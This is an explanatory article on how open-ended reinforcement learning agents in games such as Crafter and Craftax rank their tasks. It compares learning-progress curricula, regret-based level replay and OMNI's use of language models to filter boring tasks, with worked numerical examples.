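# Reading the skill priorities of open-ended reinforcement learning agents

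## Open-ended agents and the orderings they form

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number that scores the result, and changes so that well-scored behaviour becomes more likely. In the textbook case, the agent learns one task. An open-ended agent trains in a world with many possible tasks and no single final one. It cannot practise or pursue them all at once, so either the agent or the system that trains it has to rank them.

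People tend to call any such ranking the agent's "priorities". The word covers at least five kinds of ranking, and a task can be at the top of one and the bottom of another for the same agent at the same time.

### How reinforcement learning works

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes a basic loop between an agent and an environment. The environment sends the agent an *observation*, such as an image of its surroundings. The agent updates its internal state, a summary of what it has observed so far, and a function called the *policy* maps that state to an *action*. The environment changes in response and sends the next observation. The agent also receives a *reward*, a single number that scores what just happened.

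The policy is usually a neural network, which is a large set of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts these numbers so that actions leading to more reward become more probable. It doesn't produce an explicit list of goals, so anyone who wants one has to obtain it another way.

What training tries to increase is the total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. This total is the *return*:

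$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example $\gamma$ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. The *value function* gives the expected return from a given state if the agent keeps its current policy. An agent standing beside a tree, for example, has received no reward yet, but its state has a high value if collecting wood is rewarded and the agent usually manages to collect it. In practice a neural network called the *critic* estimates the value function, and training uses its predictions to improve the policy, as Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) explain in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*.

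Some policies take a goal as an extra input, so a person or a program can give the same network different tasks. The agent's *competence* at a task is then the probability that it succeeds when given that task. A *skill* is learned behaviour that brings about a particular outcome with some reliability.

### What makes an environment open-ended

Researchers disagree about what "open-ended" means. In *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) traced the term's use for intelligent machines back to 1969. They found that some writers applied it to environments that supply an endless sequence of new problems, and others to agents that generate their own goals out of something like curiosity. They themselves call a process open-ended if it never stops producing, from time to time, things that an observer considers novel.

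*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) adds the condition that the products must also be learnable, meaning that a longer history makes the next one easier to predict. A television that keeps changing channel fails this test because, although each change may be a surprise, the earlier channels don't help predict the next. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that a system can be novel and learnable while the agent gets no better at anything. They ask how much information about the environment an agent needs to reach a given level of reward, and call an environment open-ended only if some agent can keep raising that amount at a linear rate. They develop the idea for bandits, simple problems in which the agent repeatedly picks an option and receives a reward, and prove that several classical bandits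 do not qualify.

The games that researchers use may not meet the stricter definitions of open-endedness, since a fixed list of achievements eventually runs out. *CODE-SHARP* (2026) describes the skill space of one such game, Craftax, as "vast and ostensibly open-ended", and "ostensibly" seems accurate. A weaker condition is enough for studying priorities, though. *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs* (Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco, 2026) characterises open-ended reinforcement learning by the absence of a predefined final objective. When there is no such objective and time is limited, someone or something has to decide which task to learn when, which is how Sigaud and colleagues state the problem of designing a curriculum.

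### Crafter and Craftax

Much of the work on these questions uses Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game that Hafner (2021) introduced in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*. It resembles a simplified Minecraft, a video game about gathering materials and building with them. Each episode takes place in a newly generated world of 64 by 64 cells, with grassland, forests, lakes, mountains and caves. The episode ends when the agent's health reaches zero or after 10,000 steps. The agent receives a small image of the nine-by-seven cells around it, with its health, supplies and tools shown underneath. Its 17 actions include moving, sleeping, interacting with whatever is in front of it, placing objects and making tools. It has to eat, drink and sleep, and zombies and skeletons attack it.

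Crafter defines 22 achievements:

- collecting wood, stone, coal, iron, diamond, saplings and water;
- placing a table, a furnace, a plant and a stone;
- making a pickaxe and a sword in each of wood, stone and iron;
- eating a cow and eating a grown plant;
- defeating a zombie and defeating a skeleton;
- waking up after sleep.

The agent earns a reward of 1 the first time it unlocks each achievement in an episode, and nothing for repeating it. It also loses 0.1 for each health point lost and gains 0.1 for each one regained. For evaluation, Hafner records how often an agent unlocks each achievement and combines the 22 rates into one score.

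Many achievements depend on others. These fixed dependencies form the *technology tree*, and the main branch runs as follows:

| To do this | the agent needs |
|---|---|
| Place a table | wood |
| Make a wood pickaxe | a table nearby; wood |
| Collect stone | a wood pickaxe |
| Make a stone pickaxe | a table nearby; wood and stone |
| Place a furnace | stone |
| Collect iron | a stone pickaxe |
| Make an iron pickaxe | a table and a furnace nearby; wood, coal and iron |
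| Collect a diamond | an iron pickaxe |

Attempting an achievement without meeting its requirements has no effect. An agent must therefore unlock nine other achievements, including collecting coal, before it can collect a diamond in the same episode. Others, such as drinking or sleeping, are not among these requirements, and an agent can reach them in any order. This matters when interpreting an agent, because one that always collects wood before stone may do so only because of the game's rules, in which case a completely different agent would show the same order.

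Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *Craftax*, made two successors. Craftax-Classic is a rewrite of Crafter that keeps the 22 achievements and runs up to 250 times faster. Craftax proper is a much larger game, with nine floors joined by ladders, 43 actions, 19 kinds of creature where Crafter has three, and potions whose effects change from one episode to the next. Its achievements pay 1, 3, 5 or 8 according to difficulty. Matthews and colleagues graded them because a flat reward of 1 gave agents too little reason to enter the dungeons, where they usually died quickly. (The text of the paper gives 65 achievements, but its full list has 67, and it takes all 67 to reach the stated maximum reward of 226.)

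Craftax has an ending. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025), which extends the game to several agents, describes beating it as getting through all nine floors, and the last floor has a boss. This doesn't quite fit the idea of a world without a final task. But the reward covers dozens of separate outcomes, most of them far from the boss, and an agent has to divide its time among them.

### Five orderings called a priority

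*Training priority* is the share of practice that a training system gives to a task at a given moment. The program that runs the training holds it, and the policy need not contain any trace of it. In the setup that Pantè and colleagues describe, a separate program assesses the agent's performance on each task and picks the next one. Anyone with the training logs can count the episodes spent on each task. Some systems rank whole worlds instead of tasks. Prioritised level replay, one of the methods in *Craftax*, stores generated worlds in which the agent seems to fall far short of the best attainable return and trains the agent on them again. When every episode is an ordinary game of Crafter, no program prioritises tasks or worlds, and what the agent practises depends on where its own actions lead.

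The *acquisition order* is the order in which skills first become reliable during training. It is a fact about the training run's history, and no component of the agent stores it. To observe it, researchers save copies of the agent at intervals and test each copy. They also have to choose a threshold for reliability, and a 50% threshold can give a different order from a 90% one.

Some agents consist of separate skills and a *selection rule* that decides which skill to use next. The rule operates while the agent acts, so researchers can observe it in a log of its choices, or in its code if a person or a language model wrote it as code. An agent with one undivided policy may behave as though it were switching between skills, but it has no separate rule to inspect.

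The *weight of a reward in the agent's value estimates* is harder to measure. The agent's critic predicts a total return, which is in principle the sum of the returns expected from each source of reward, such as wood, a pickaxe or recovering health. A reward's weight is the size of its part of that sum. The weights are properties of the critic, but an ordinary critic outputs only the total, so researchers must train one that outputs each part separately. The weights also change from state to state. In many algorithms, the critic affects behaviour only through training, while the policy alone picks the actions.

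A *preference ranking* is the order of goals that an observer infers from which goal the agent pursues when several are available. It describes a pattern in the agent's behaviour, and the network need not store it as a list. The natural place to look for it is a situation where two goals are within reach and the agent has to pursue one first.

These orderings influence each other. Extra practice on a task often brings its skill forward in the acquisition order, and the critic's estimates help shape the policy, whose choices an observer reads as preferences. The orderings can still differ, as a short example shows.

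### One agent, several answers

A hypothetical agent is partway through training in Crafter. Its policy takes a task as input, and its trainers have set it three tasks many times each. It collects wood in 98% of attempts, makes a stone pickaxe in 40%, and never gets a diamond. Its success rate on the pickaxe is rising. Which of these tasks is the agent's top priority?

The agent learned to collect wood first. This is the only one of the three skills that is reliable, and Crafter's technology tree rules out the reverse order because every stone pickaxe requires collected wood. The order is therefore due in good part to Crafter's rules, and perhaps little of it is due to this agent.

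Ranking the tasks by training priority gives a different order, which depends on how the training system chooses tasks. If it favours tasks with high learning progress, meaning recent change in competence, the stone pickaxe comes first, because the agent has almost no room left to improve on wood and its success rate on the diamond is still zero. A system that concentrated on failures would put the diamond first, and one that divided practice evenly would have no first task. The three percentages are compatible with all these systems, so an outsider needs the system's rule or its logs to determine the order.

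Deriving value estimates from the percentages requires some assumptions. Suppose that the agent plays an ordinary episode with a reward of 1 for each achievement, that its success rates carry over, and that it gets wood after about 20 steps and the pickaxe after about 200. With a discount factor of 0.99, an accurate critic would value wood at $0.98 \times 0.99^{20}$, or about 0.80, at the start of the episode. It would value the pickaxe at $0.40 \times 0.99^{200}$, or about 0.05, and the diamond at 0. Once the agent collects wood 20 steps later, the value of wood drops to 0 because Crafter rewards it only once. The pickaxe, now at about 0.07, becomes the highest of the three. The order of wood and the pickaxe therefore reverses within seconds of play, without the agent learning anything new.

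Three success rates are not enough to determine this agent's selection rule, or even whether it has one. If it does, what it selects will depend on its situation at the time. For example, a sensible rule would have an agent with no items collect wood first, even if its assigned task were to get a diamond.

The figures also don't establish the agent's preference ranking. The 98% measures how often the agent collects wood when told to, not what it would pursue without instructions. The zero is the most misleading of the three figures. An agent that ignores diamonds scores zero, but so does one that heads for every diamond in view and tries to mine it without an iron pickaxe. Reading the success rates as preferences would rank diamonds last for both agents, which would be badly wrong for the second.

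### Readable and faithful orderings

An ordering is *readable* if a person can correctly tell from it what ranks above what. It is *faithful* if it matches what actually drives the agent's learning or behaviour. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) makes a similar distinction for language-processing models, between how convincing an explanation is to people (plausibility) and how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning (faithfulness). It notes that an explanation can have either without the other. Readability is a little stricter than plausibility, because a person can find a chart convincing and still misread it.

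If the invented agent's success rates are presented as a ranking of what it pursues, the ranking is easy to read, since 98 is clearly more than 40, but it may not be faithful. An ordering can also be faithful but hard to read. A training system might spread practice over thousands of tasks and revise the shares every few minutes. Its log would record exactly what the agent practised, but a person might be unable to tell from it which of two tasks ranked higher. The same log could also be faithful as an account of training priority and wrong as an account of preferences, so whether an ordering is faithful depends on what it is meant to describe.

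Researchers can check readability by quizzing people, but faithfulness is harder to check because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, calls this "an open validation problem" because the available tests are indirect, rest on different assumptions, and may give conflicting results.

*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) studies a trained policy indirectly, by approximating it with a simpler model, such as a decision tree. It measures fidelity as the percentage of states in which the two choose the same action. Separately, it asks people to predict the tree's action and counts how often they are right. Someone who predicts the tree perfectly could still be wrong about the original agent wherever the two differ. Matching actions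 also do not guarantee matching priorities, because the tree and the policy could agree in every tested state and still favour different goals in an untested one.

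## Training priorities based on learning progress

Training priority is the easiest of the five orderings to obtain, because a program has to compute it before picking the next task. It is harder to interpret, because it is often based on learning progress, the recent change in the agent's competence on a task, and quite different situations can produce the same score.

Learning progress is used to set training priorities because a changing success rate suggests that practice is having an effect. Practice does little for tasks the agent already performs reliably. It also does little for tasks the agent always fails, since the agent never receives the reward that would shape its behaviour. Ideally, a trainer would know how much the agent would improve with more practice. Nobody can observe that in advance, so most systems use past progress instead, as Gaven, Carta and colleagues note in *MAGELLAN*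 (2025).

### From success rates to shares of practice

*Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021), a study of a Minecraft agent by researchers at OpenAI, sets out one version of the calculation in full. The system repeatedly sets the agent each task and records the fraction $s$ of attempts that succeed. Single measurements are noisy, so the system keeps two running averages per task:

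$$p_{\text{fast}} \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{fast}} + \alpha s, \qquad p_{\text{slow}} \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{slow}} + \alpha\, p_{\text{fast}}$$

The constant $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much each new value counts. The fast average follows the measurements, and the slow average follows the fast one with a lag. The fast average is therefore above the slow one while the agent improves at a task and below it while the agent gets worse. The two averages converge once the success rate settles.

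How far back to look is a compromise. Kanitscheider and colleagues work it out for a simpler estimator, which compares two measurements of $n$ attempts each with an interval $\Delta t$ between them. Its expected squared error is roughly

$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{n\,\Delta t^2} + \frac{1}{4}(\mu'')^2\,\Delta t^2$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single attempt's outcome and $\mu''$ is the curvature of the true success curve. A short interval makes the first term large, because the estimator mostly picks up noise. A long one makes the second term large, because the estimate is out of date. The noise can be considerable. For a task with a 40% success rate, the difference between two measurements of 20 attempts has a standard error of about 0.15, even if the agent has learned nothing in between. With 200 attempts each, the error is about 0.05.

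Averaging also causes a delay. Suppose that $\alpha$ is 0.1 and that an agent suddenly switches from never succeeding at a task to always succeeding. The gap between the averages keeps growing until the ninth or tenth measurement, even though the agent has had nothing left to learn since the first. A task can therefore keep a high priority for some time after the agent has mastered it.

The next step partly corrects for this. Before comparing the averages, the system passes both through a reweighting function:

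$$f(p) = \frac{(1-p_\theta)\,p}{p + p_\theta(1-2p)}, \qquad p_\theta = 0.1$$

The function leaves 0 and 1 unchanged and stretches the low end of the scale. With $p_\theta$ at 0.1, it multiplies the odds (the probability of success divided by that of failure) by nine, so a success rate of 0.1 becomes 0.5. A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 then counts as a rise of 0.19, and one from 0.6 to 0.7 as only 0.02. Kanitscheider and colleagues chose this function because they preferred an agent with some success at many tasks to one that did a few perfectly. In the overnight example, reweighting moves the largest gap to the second measurement.

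Learning progress is the absolute difference between the reweighted averages:

$$LP = |f(p_{\text{fast}}) - f(p_{\text{slow}})|$$

Because of the absolute value, a loss of competence raises the score just as a gain does, so the agent practices tasks again when it starts to forget them. Kanitscheider and colleagues call this measure bidirectional. Their unidirectional measure counts gains and sets losses to zero.

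The system then turns the scores into sampling probabilities. Kanitscheider and colleagues subtract the mean score, divide by the standard deviation, apply an S-shaped function centred on the 90th percentile of a normal distribution, and rescale the results to sum to one. They intend this to put about 90% of practice on roughly a fifth of the tasks. The function flattens at the top, which stops one or two tasks from taking up nearly all the practice. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) reuses the method in Crafter with a correction for how often random actions succeed.

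MAGELLAN has a simpler rule. It skips the reweighting and, once training is under way, gives 80% of practice to tasks in proportion to their progress and spreads the other 20% evenly over all $N$ tasks:

$$P(i) = 0.8\,\frac{LP_i}{\sum_j LP_j} + \frac{0.2}{N}$$

The even share matters most for tasks with a score of zero. Without it, a system that measures competence only during practice would never attempt these tasks again, so their scores could never change.

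### The three-task agent again

The hypothetical Crafter agent from the previous section collects wood in 98% of attempts, makes a stone pickaxe in 40% and never gets a diamond. Suppose that these are its fast averages and that only the pickaxe's slow average differs. The simpler rule then gives the following shares:

| Task | Fast | Slow | Progress | Share of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect wood | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 | 6.7% |
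| Make a stone pickaxe | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 86.7% |
| Collect a diamond | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.7% |

The pickaxe clearly has the highest priority. Suppose that, after all this practice with pickaxes, the agent gets worse at collecting wood, and its fast average for wood falls to 0.83 while the slow one is still at 0.98. Wood and the pickaxe then both have a progress of 0.15, and each gets 46.7% of practice, even though the agent is forgetting how to collect wood and still learning the pickaxe task. Someone who saw only a log of the shares could wrongly conclude that the agent was improving equally at both. Saving the two averages as well would prevent this mistake, and the program already has them.

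Reweighting would break this particular tie. Wood's drop is at the top of the scale, so it shrinks to 0.020, while the pickaxe's rise becomes 0.107. The shares are then about 19% for wood, 74% for the pickaxe and 7% for the diamond. The tie breaks because the function favours low success rates. The direction of change has no effect, so a fall from 0.40 to 0.25 on the pickaxe would also score 0.107.

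The zeros in the table are just as ambiguous. Wood and the diamond have the same score and the same share, although the agent almost always succeeds at wood and has never succeeded at the diamond. Reweighting can't distinguish them, because two equal averages stay equal when reweighted. The same problem occurs with measures that don't use running averages of success. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) derives its measure of progress from the updates to the network's weights, and it also gives low scores to both difficult tasks and learned ones.

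Learning progress can also be zero because the success rate has levelled off below 100%. Kanitscheider and colleagues give the example of jungle planks, which a Minecraft agent can collect only if it starts in a jungle. If 20% of episodes start there, even a perfect agent has a success rate of 20%, and learning progress settles at zero once the agent reaches that rate.

The success rate is enough to distinguish the wood task from the diamond task. It doesn't show whether the diamond is impossible to get or the agent just hasn't learned the earlier steps, and past progress gives no basis for ranking such tasks against each other, as Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel point out in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026).

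Shares are also relative, so a large share doesn't show that the agent is learning the task quickly. If every other task has a progress of exactly zero, a task with a progress of 0.01 gets the whole 80%, and that 0.01 may be noise.

### The 2021 Minecraft study

Kanitscheider and colleagues tested their method on 107 Minecraft items, ranging from dirt to diamond tools. In each attempt, the agent had five minutes of game time to obtain one specified item for a reward of 1. They counted an item as learned if the agent obtained it in more than 5% of attempts. This threshold is low, but they wanted the agent to learn a wide range of items.

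| How the system chose the item | Bonus for collecting items other than the target | Items learned |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly | None | 17 |
| Evenly | For all items | 43 |
| Evenly | For items the agent could not yet reliably get | about 70 |
| By progress, gains only | For items the agent could not yet reliably get | 79 |
| By progress, gains and losses | For items the agent could not yet reliably get | 82 |

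The fair comparison for judging learning progress is between 82 and about 70, because the difference between 82 and 17 also includes the effect of the bonus, which only the better agent had. Each figure comes from a single run, since a run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors, but Kanitscheider and colleagues report that results varied little between runs.

The bonus also makes the sampling probabilities harder to interpret. It rewarded the agent for collecting items regardless of the current target, with the amount halved for each further copy of an item. In the later conditions, the bonus no longer applied to an item once the agent's success rate on it passed 10%. An agent with a torch as its target could still be rewarded for collecting a dozen other items, and get better at collecting them. The probabilities are an exact record of the targets the system set, but not of everything the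 agent practised.

The two progress-based runs show why a measure of learning progress should count losses as well as gains. When it counted only gains, the number of learned items repeatedly collapsed and recovered. Kanitscheider and colleagues use saplings to explain the cycle. When the agent gets better at finding saplings, the system sets that target more often, and the agent spends more time on the surface. This improves its results on other surface items, which then also get more practice. Meanwhile, the agent forgets how to obtain underground items, and a measure that ignores losses doesn't prevent this. Only 24 of the 107 items are surface items, so the total drops sharply. Because the underground skills came back after only 1,000 to 2,000 training steps, Kanitscheider and colleagues concluded that much of the ability was still latent in the network. If they are right, a success rate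 near zero doesn't always mean that an agent has lost a skill.

The study also contains a real example of the ambiguous zero. The researchers later realised that their target list included six further items that the agent had no way of obtaining. They report that the final agent obtained 82 items more than 5% of the time, four items less often than that, and 27 never. The total is 113, which is 107 plus the six impossible items, so the 27 presumably consist of 21 items that the agent could have learned and six that it could not. Telling the two groups apart required knowledge of the game, because neither the agent's success rates nor its progress scores distinguish them.

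### MAGELLAN: estimating competence from a goal's description

Keeping separate averages for 107 items is manageable but becomes impractical for tens of thousands of goals. For its accuracy tests, MAGELLAN used a reference method that tested the agent 2,048 times on each of a few groups of goals after every 1,000 training episodes. Testing each of 25,000 goals 2,048 times would take about 51 million episodes per round, while the main training runs lasted 500,000 episodes in total. Updating a goal's estimate only when the agent practises that goal takes less computation, but it misses any improvement that carries over from similar goals and provides no information about goals the agent has never tried.

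Gaven and colleagues instead train a model to predict competence from the text of the goal. Their agent is a language model, Flan-T5 with 248 million parameters, which reads a description of its situation and chooses an action. A second version of the same model reads a goal and its starting situation, and a small network on top converts the model's internal representation of that text into a predicted probability of success. They train this predictor on the goals and outcomes of the agent's 5,000 most recent episodes. Because goals with similar meanings have similar representations, a success on one goal also raises the prediction for similar goals.

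To get from competence to progress, the system needs to know what the predictor would have estimated earlier. It therefore keeps the predictor's last 100 sets of weights, saving one after every 32 updates of the policy. For any goal $g$, it runs the newest and the oldest version and takes the difference:

$$LP(g) = |C_{\text{now}}(g) - C_{\text{past}}(g)|$$

Here $C$ is the predicted probability of success. This works even for a goal the agent has never practised, because both versions can take the goal's description as input.

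Gaven and colleagues describe this as metacognition, an agent's monitoring of its own abilities. The term is a little generous, because the predictor learns from the policy's results without access to its inner workings. The two start from the same language model, but each has its own set of trained adjustments. A version in which they shared these adjustments learned more slowly and never mastered the hardest goals.

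#### The Little-Zoo test

The test environment, Little-Zoo, is a small text-based world. Each goal combines an instruction, such as "grow lion", with a scene of a few objects. The agent grows a plant by bringing water to a seed, a herbivore by bringing a grown plant to a baby herbivore, and a carnivore by bringing a grown herbivore to a baby carnivore. Grasping an object takes at least two actions, and growing a carnivore takes at least ten. The agent may use about one and a half times the minimum number of actions.

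Of the roughly 20 million combinations, 92% are impossible goals. The scene may lack the object, the instruction may be to grow a desk, or there may be a baby coyote and a baby cow but no water. With so many impossible goals, random exploration could not find anything useful within the computing budget, so Gaven and colleagues drew smaller sets with 80% impossible goals, 16% grasping, 3.2% plants, 0.7% herbivores and 0.1% carnivores. A set of 25,000 therefore contains only a few dozen carnivore goals.

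The researchers trained agents for 500,000 episodes with each of four ways of choosing goals, and repeated each eight times. The four methods were MAGELLAN, even sampling, tracking progress separately for each goal, and tracking progress for groups of goals that experts had defined in advance. MAGELLAN was the only method without expert groups that reached 90% success in all four categories of possible goals. All four methods did about equally well on grasping tasks but differed on growing tasks. Agents with per-goal tracking never mastered growing carnivores.

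Agents that used the expert groups learned even faster than MAGELLAN's. Gaven and colleagues attribute this to exploration, since picking evenly among groups makes it easy to avoid impossible goals, which have their own group. The advantage was clearest in a test where they took an agent that had mastered grasping and plants but was making no progress on any goal, and replaced all its goals with new ones. The progress estimates then gave no guidance about which goals to practice. Sampling evenly over goals would pick a herbivore goal about once in 140 episodes, while sampling evenly over the five groups would pick one once in five. In another test, they replaced the goals while the agent was still learning carnivores. MAGELLAN's estimates carried over to the new carnivore goals, and its agent learned about as fast as those using the expert groups.

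#### Predictions for unseen goals

Gaven and colleagues also checked the competence estimates on goals that the agents had not trained on. The table gives the average gap, over the course of training, between the predicted and the actual success rate:

| Goals | MAGELLAN | Per-goal tracking | Expert groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Grow plant | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Grow herbivore | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
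| Grow carnivore | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Mean | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.09 |

Per-goal tracking has no data on an unseen goal, so it predicts a success rate of zero, and its error equals the agent's actual success rate. It scored perfectly on carnivores because its agents always failed at that goal. Each method made predictions about the agents it had trained, so the columns describe agents with different abilities. This difference accounts for part, but not all, of the gap between 0.11 and 0.53.

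MAGELLAN overestimated the agents' competence on unseen carnivore goals, with an error of 0.30, and using the expert groups led to much the same mistake. This may matter less for setting priorities, because learning progress is the difference between two predictions, and an error that is the same in both cancels out. But the errors Gaven and colleagues report are in predicted competence, and they don't show how often this cancellation happens.

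#### A map of the goals

Gaven and colleagues mapped the predictor's internal representations using t-SNE, a technique that flattens many dimensions into two while trying to keep neighbours together. Each point on the map is a goal, shaded by its predicted success. Before training, the different kinds of goal are mixed together and predicted success is about 0.5 everywhere. By the end, the possible goals form clusters in an area of high predicted success, and the impossible ones lie apart from them, in subgroups according to what is missing, such as water or a plant. Maps from intermediate stages show plant goals gathering next to the high-success area before the agent has mastered them.

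This structure comes from training. When the researchers kept the language model's representations fixed and trained only the small network on top, the agents got no further than growing plants.

The map shows predicted success, whereas the system chooses goals by predicted progress. The map therefore separates mastered goals from impossible ones, which both have zero progress. However, it doesn't show which goals are truly impossible. In the final map from one run, a few carnivore goals sit among the impossible ones, probably because the agent had not fully mastered that category. "Goals with low predicted success" would be a more accurate label for that region.

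### What a high rank means under other rules

Other training systems rank tasks by difficulty, regret or the variance of value estimates, so a high rank means something different in each.

Difficulty rules favour tasks at which the agent sometimes succeeds. Pappalardo (2026), in *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*, draws goals evenly from those with a predicted failure rate between 10% and 90%, after the agent has had some episodes to adapt. Goals are either eligible or ineligible, with no ranking within either group. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, use a graded score, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate. They interpret $p$ as the chance of a useful success and $1-p$ as the room for improvement. The score is highest at 50% and does not depend on whether the rate is changing, so jungle planks, stuck at 20%, would keep a score of 0.16.

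Regret is the gap between the return that the best possible agent would get and the return that this agent gets. In principle, it solves one of the problems with zeros, because an impossible task has no regret (even the best agent fails) while a possible but unlearned task has a great deal. For the three-task agent, assuming that a perfect agent always succeeds and ignoring discounting, the scores compare as follows:

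| Score | Wood at 98% | Wood after the fall to 83% | Pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute progress, not reweighted | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| $p(1-p)$ | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Regret | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 1 |

Ranking by regret puts the diamond first, while the other two rules put it last or tied for last. High regret doesn't guarantee that practice will help. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) notes that randomness or hidden information can keep regret above its minimum however long the agent trains.

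In practice, nobody knows the best possible return in a complex environment, so systems use substitutes. Prioritised level replay, which ranks whole generated worlds, or levels, is the best-known example. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, score a level by the average size of the critic's errors during the last episode there:

$$S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}|A_t|, \qquad A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda A_{t+1}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

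Here $T$ is the length of the episode, $V$ is the critic's estimate, and $\delta_t$ is its error at a single step. $A_t$ is the sum of that error and a shrinking share of each later error in the episode, and $\lambda$ sets how quickly the share shrinks. A high score means that events went better or worse than the critic predicted. Jiang and colleagues called this "learning potential", and *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) later connected the method to the theory of regret. The score and the regret can differ widely. On a level that is far too hard, the critic soon learns to predict failure, its errors shrink, and the level gets a low score even though its regret is at the maximum.

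The sampling step discards more information. Jiang and colleagues base a level's chance of selection on its rank, so a narrow lead over the second-ranked level counts the same as a large one. They also mix in a preference for levels that the agent hasn't visited for a while, so a level may be selected even if its score is low.

Rutherford and colleagues tested two later substitutes for regret. One averages only the positive errors of the critic, and the other subtracts the critic's estimate from the best return so far on that level. On 2,500 levels of a simulated robot navigation task, neither reliably picked out the levels that the agent solved only some of the time. Their scores tended to rise with the agent's success rate, so a high ranking often meant that the agent had little left to learn, and agents spent much of their training on levels they had already mastered. Rutherford and colleagues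 suspect that the critic's estimates were poor because the robot could see little of its surroundings. True regret worked well where they could compute it.

*TEACH* (Chaudhary and Behera, 2026) also uses the critic, but tracks how its estimates change over time. For each goal, it averages the critic's estimate over many states and computes the variance of that average over the last ten time steps. Goals with a higher variance get more practice. On 11 simulated robot-arm, robot-hand and maze tasks, this generally led to faster learning than four other ways of choosing goals.

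TEACH ranks a goal highly when the critic's estimate for it has changed a lot recently. Variance, like absolute progress, counts a falling estimate as much as a rising one. It also exaggerates differences in speed. If two estimates change steadily and one changes twice as fast as the other, the faster one has four times the variance. An estimate that swings up and down with no overall change also scores highly, whereas much of that movement would cancel out in a comparison of fast and slow averages.

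## Training priorities supplied by language models

Learning progress shows that practice is changing an agent's success rate on a task, but not whether the task is worth learning or what the agent could learn afterwards. Someone who knows Crafter can judge much of this without watching the agent. For example, they know that collecting nine pieces of wood is much like collecting eight, and that the agent needs a wood pickaxe to collect stone. The text used to train language models contains a lot of such knowledge, so researchers have begun using the models to rank tasks for practice.

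A language model can express a ranking as labels in words, as a graph of which tasks help with which, or as computer programs. These are often easier to read than a table of sampling probabilities because they come with something like a reason. But the reason is the ranker's judgement about the tasks, usually based on a written description, and the agent may learn something else from the practice. (Some systems also use a language model to choose skills while the agent acts, which is a matter for the next section.)

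### OMNI: interesting and boring tasks

Zhang and colleagues introduced the approach in 2023 with OMNI. They worried that prioritizing tasks by learning progress could keep an agent forever practicing small variations on what it already does, such as rearranging silverware. Each arrangement is learnable, so each offers some progress. OMNI first computes priorities from learning progress and then uses a language model to filter out boring tasks.

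For Crafter, the language model was GPT-3. The prompt describes a player who wants to learn as many different skills as possible and lists the tasks the player can do well. GPT-3 then labels each of the other tasks as interesting (True) or not (False). The prompt includes three worked examples. In the first, the player can already collect wood, and the sample answer is False for collecting two or three wood and True for making a stone sword.

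The system builds up the labels in rounds:

1. It takes the unlabelled task with the highest success rate and adds it to the interesting set.
2. It asks GPT-3 which of the remaining tasks are boring, given that set.
3. It repeats both steps until every task has a label.

It then multiplies the sampling weight of every boring task by 0.001 and rescales the weights to sum to one. If learning progress gives the same weight to each of 91 tasks, and only one of them is interesting, this raises the interesting task's share of practice from 1.1% to 91.7%.

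Zhang and colleagues tested this in a version of Crafter without the survival element. They used 15 of the game's original tasks as the interesting ones and added 90 boring tasks, which were repeats such as collecting five wood or making three stone swords. A further 1,023 "extremely challenging" tasks were placeholders at which the agent always failed. The table shows how many tasks the agent learned to do at least 20% of the time, as the median of ten runs:

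| How the system chose tasks | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) | Interesting and boring tasks learned (of 105) |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 3 | 4 |
| By learning progress | 9 | 55 |
| By learning progress, filtered by GPT-3 | 14 | 82 |

As the last column shows, OMNI's agent rarely practised the tasks labelled boring but learned more of them than the agent that practised them often. Presumably, an agent that can reliably make one stone sword already has most of the skills it needs to make two. Sampling weights are therefore an unreliable record of what an agent can do.

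### Whose idea of interesting?

In this test, the experimenters decided in advance which tasks counted as interesting, and the worked examples in their prompt followed the same rule about repeats. They also wrote an "oracle" by hand that applied their classification directly, and agents trained with it did about as well as OMNI's. This is good evidence that GPT-3 could apply the experimenters' rule, but weaker evidence that it captured what people find interesting, because the oracle was not based on a survey of people.

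*A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings of 18 mathematics problems from 63 online participants and 12 language models. Each model's average ratings accounted for between 48% and 78% of the variation in the human averages. When the human sample was split in two, each half's averages accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's. By this measure, the best models agreed with people about as well as people agreed among themselves. Only one model came close to reproducing the spread of the human ratings.

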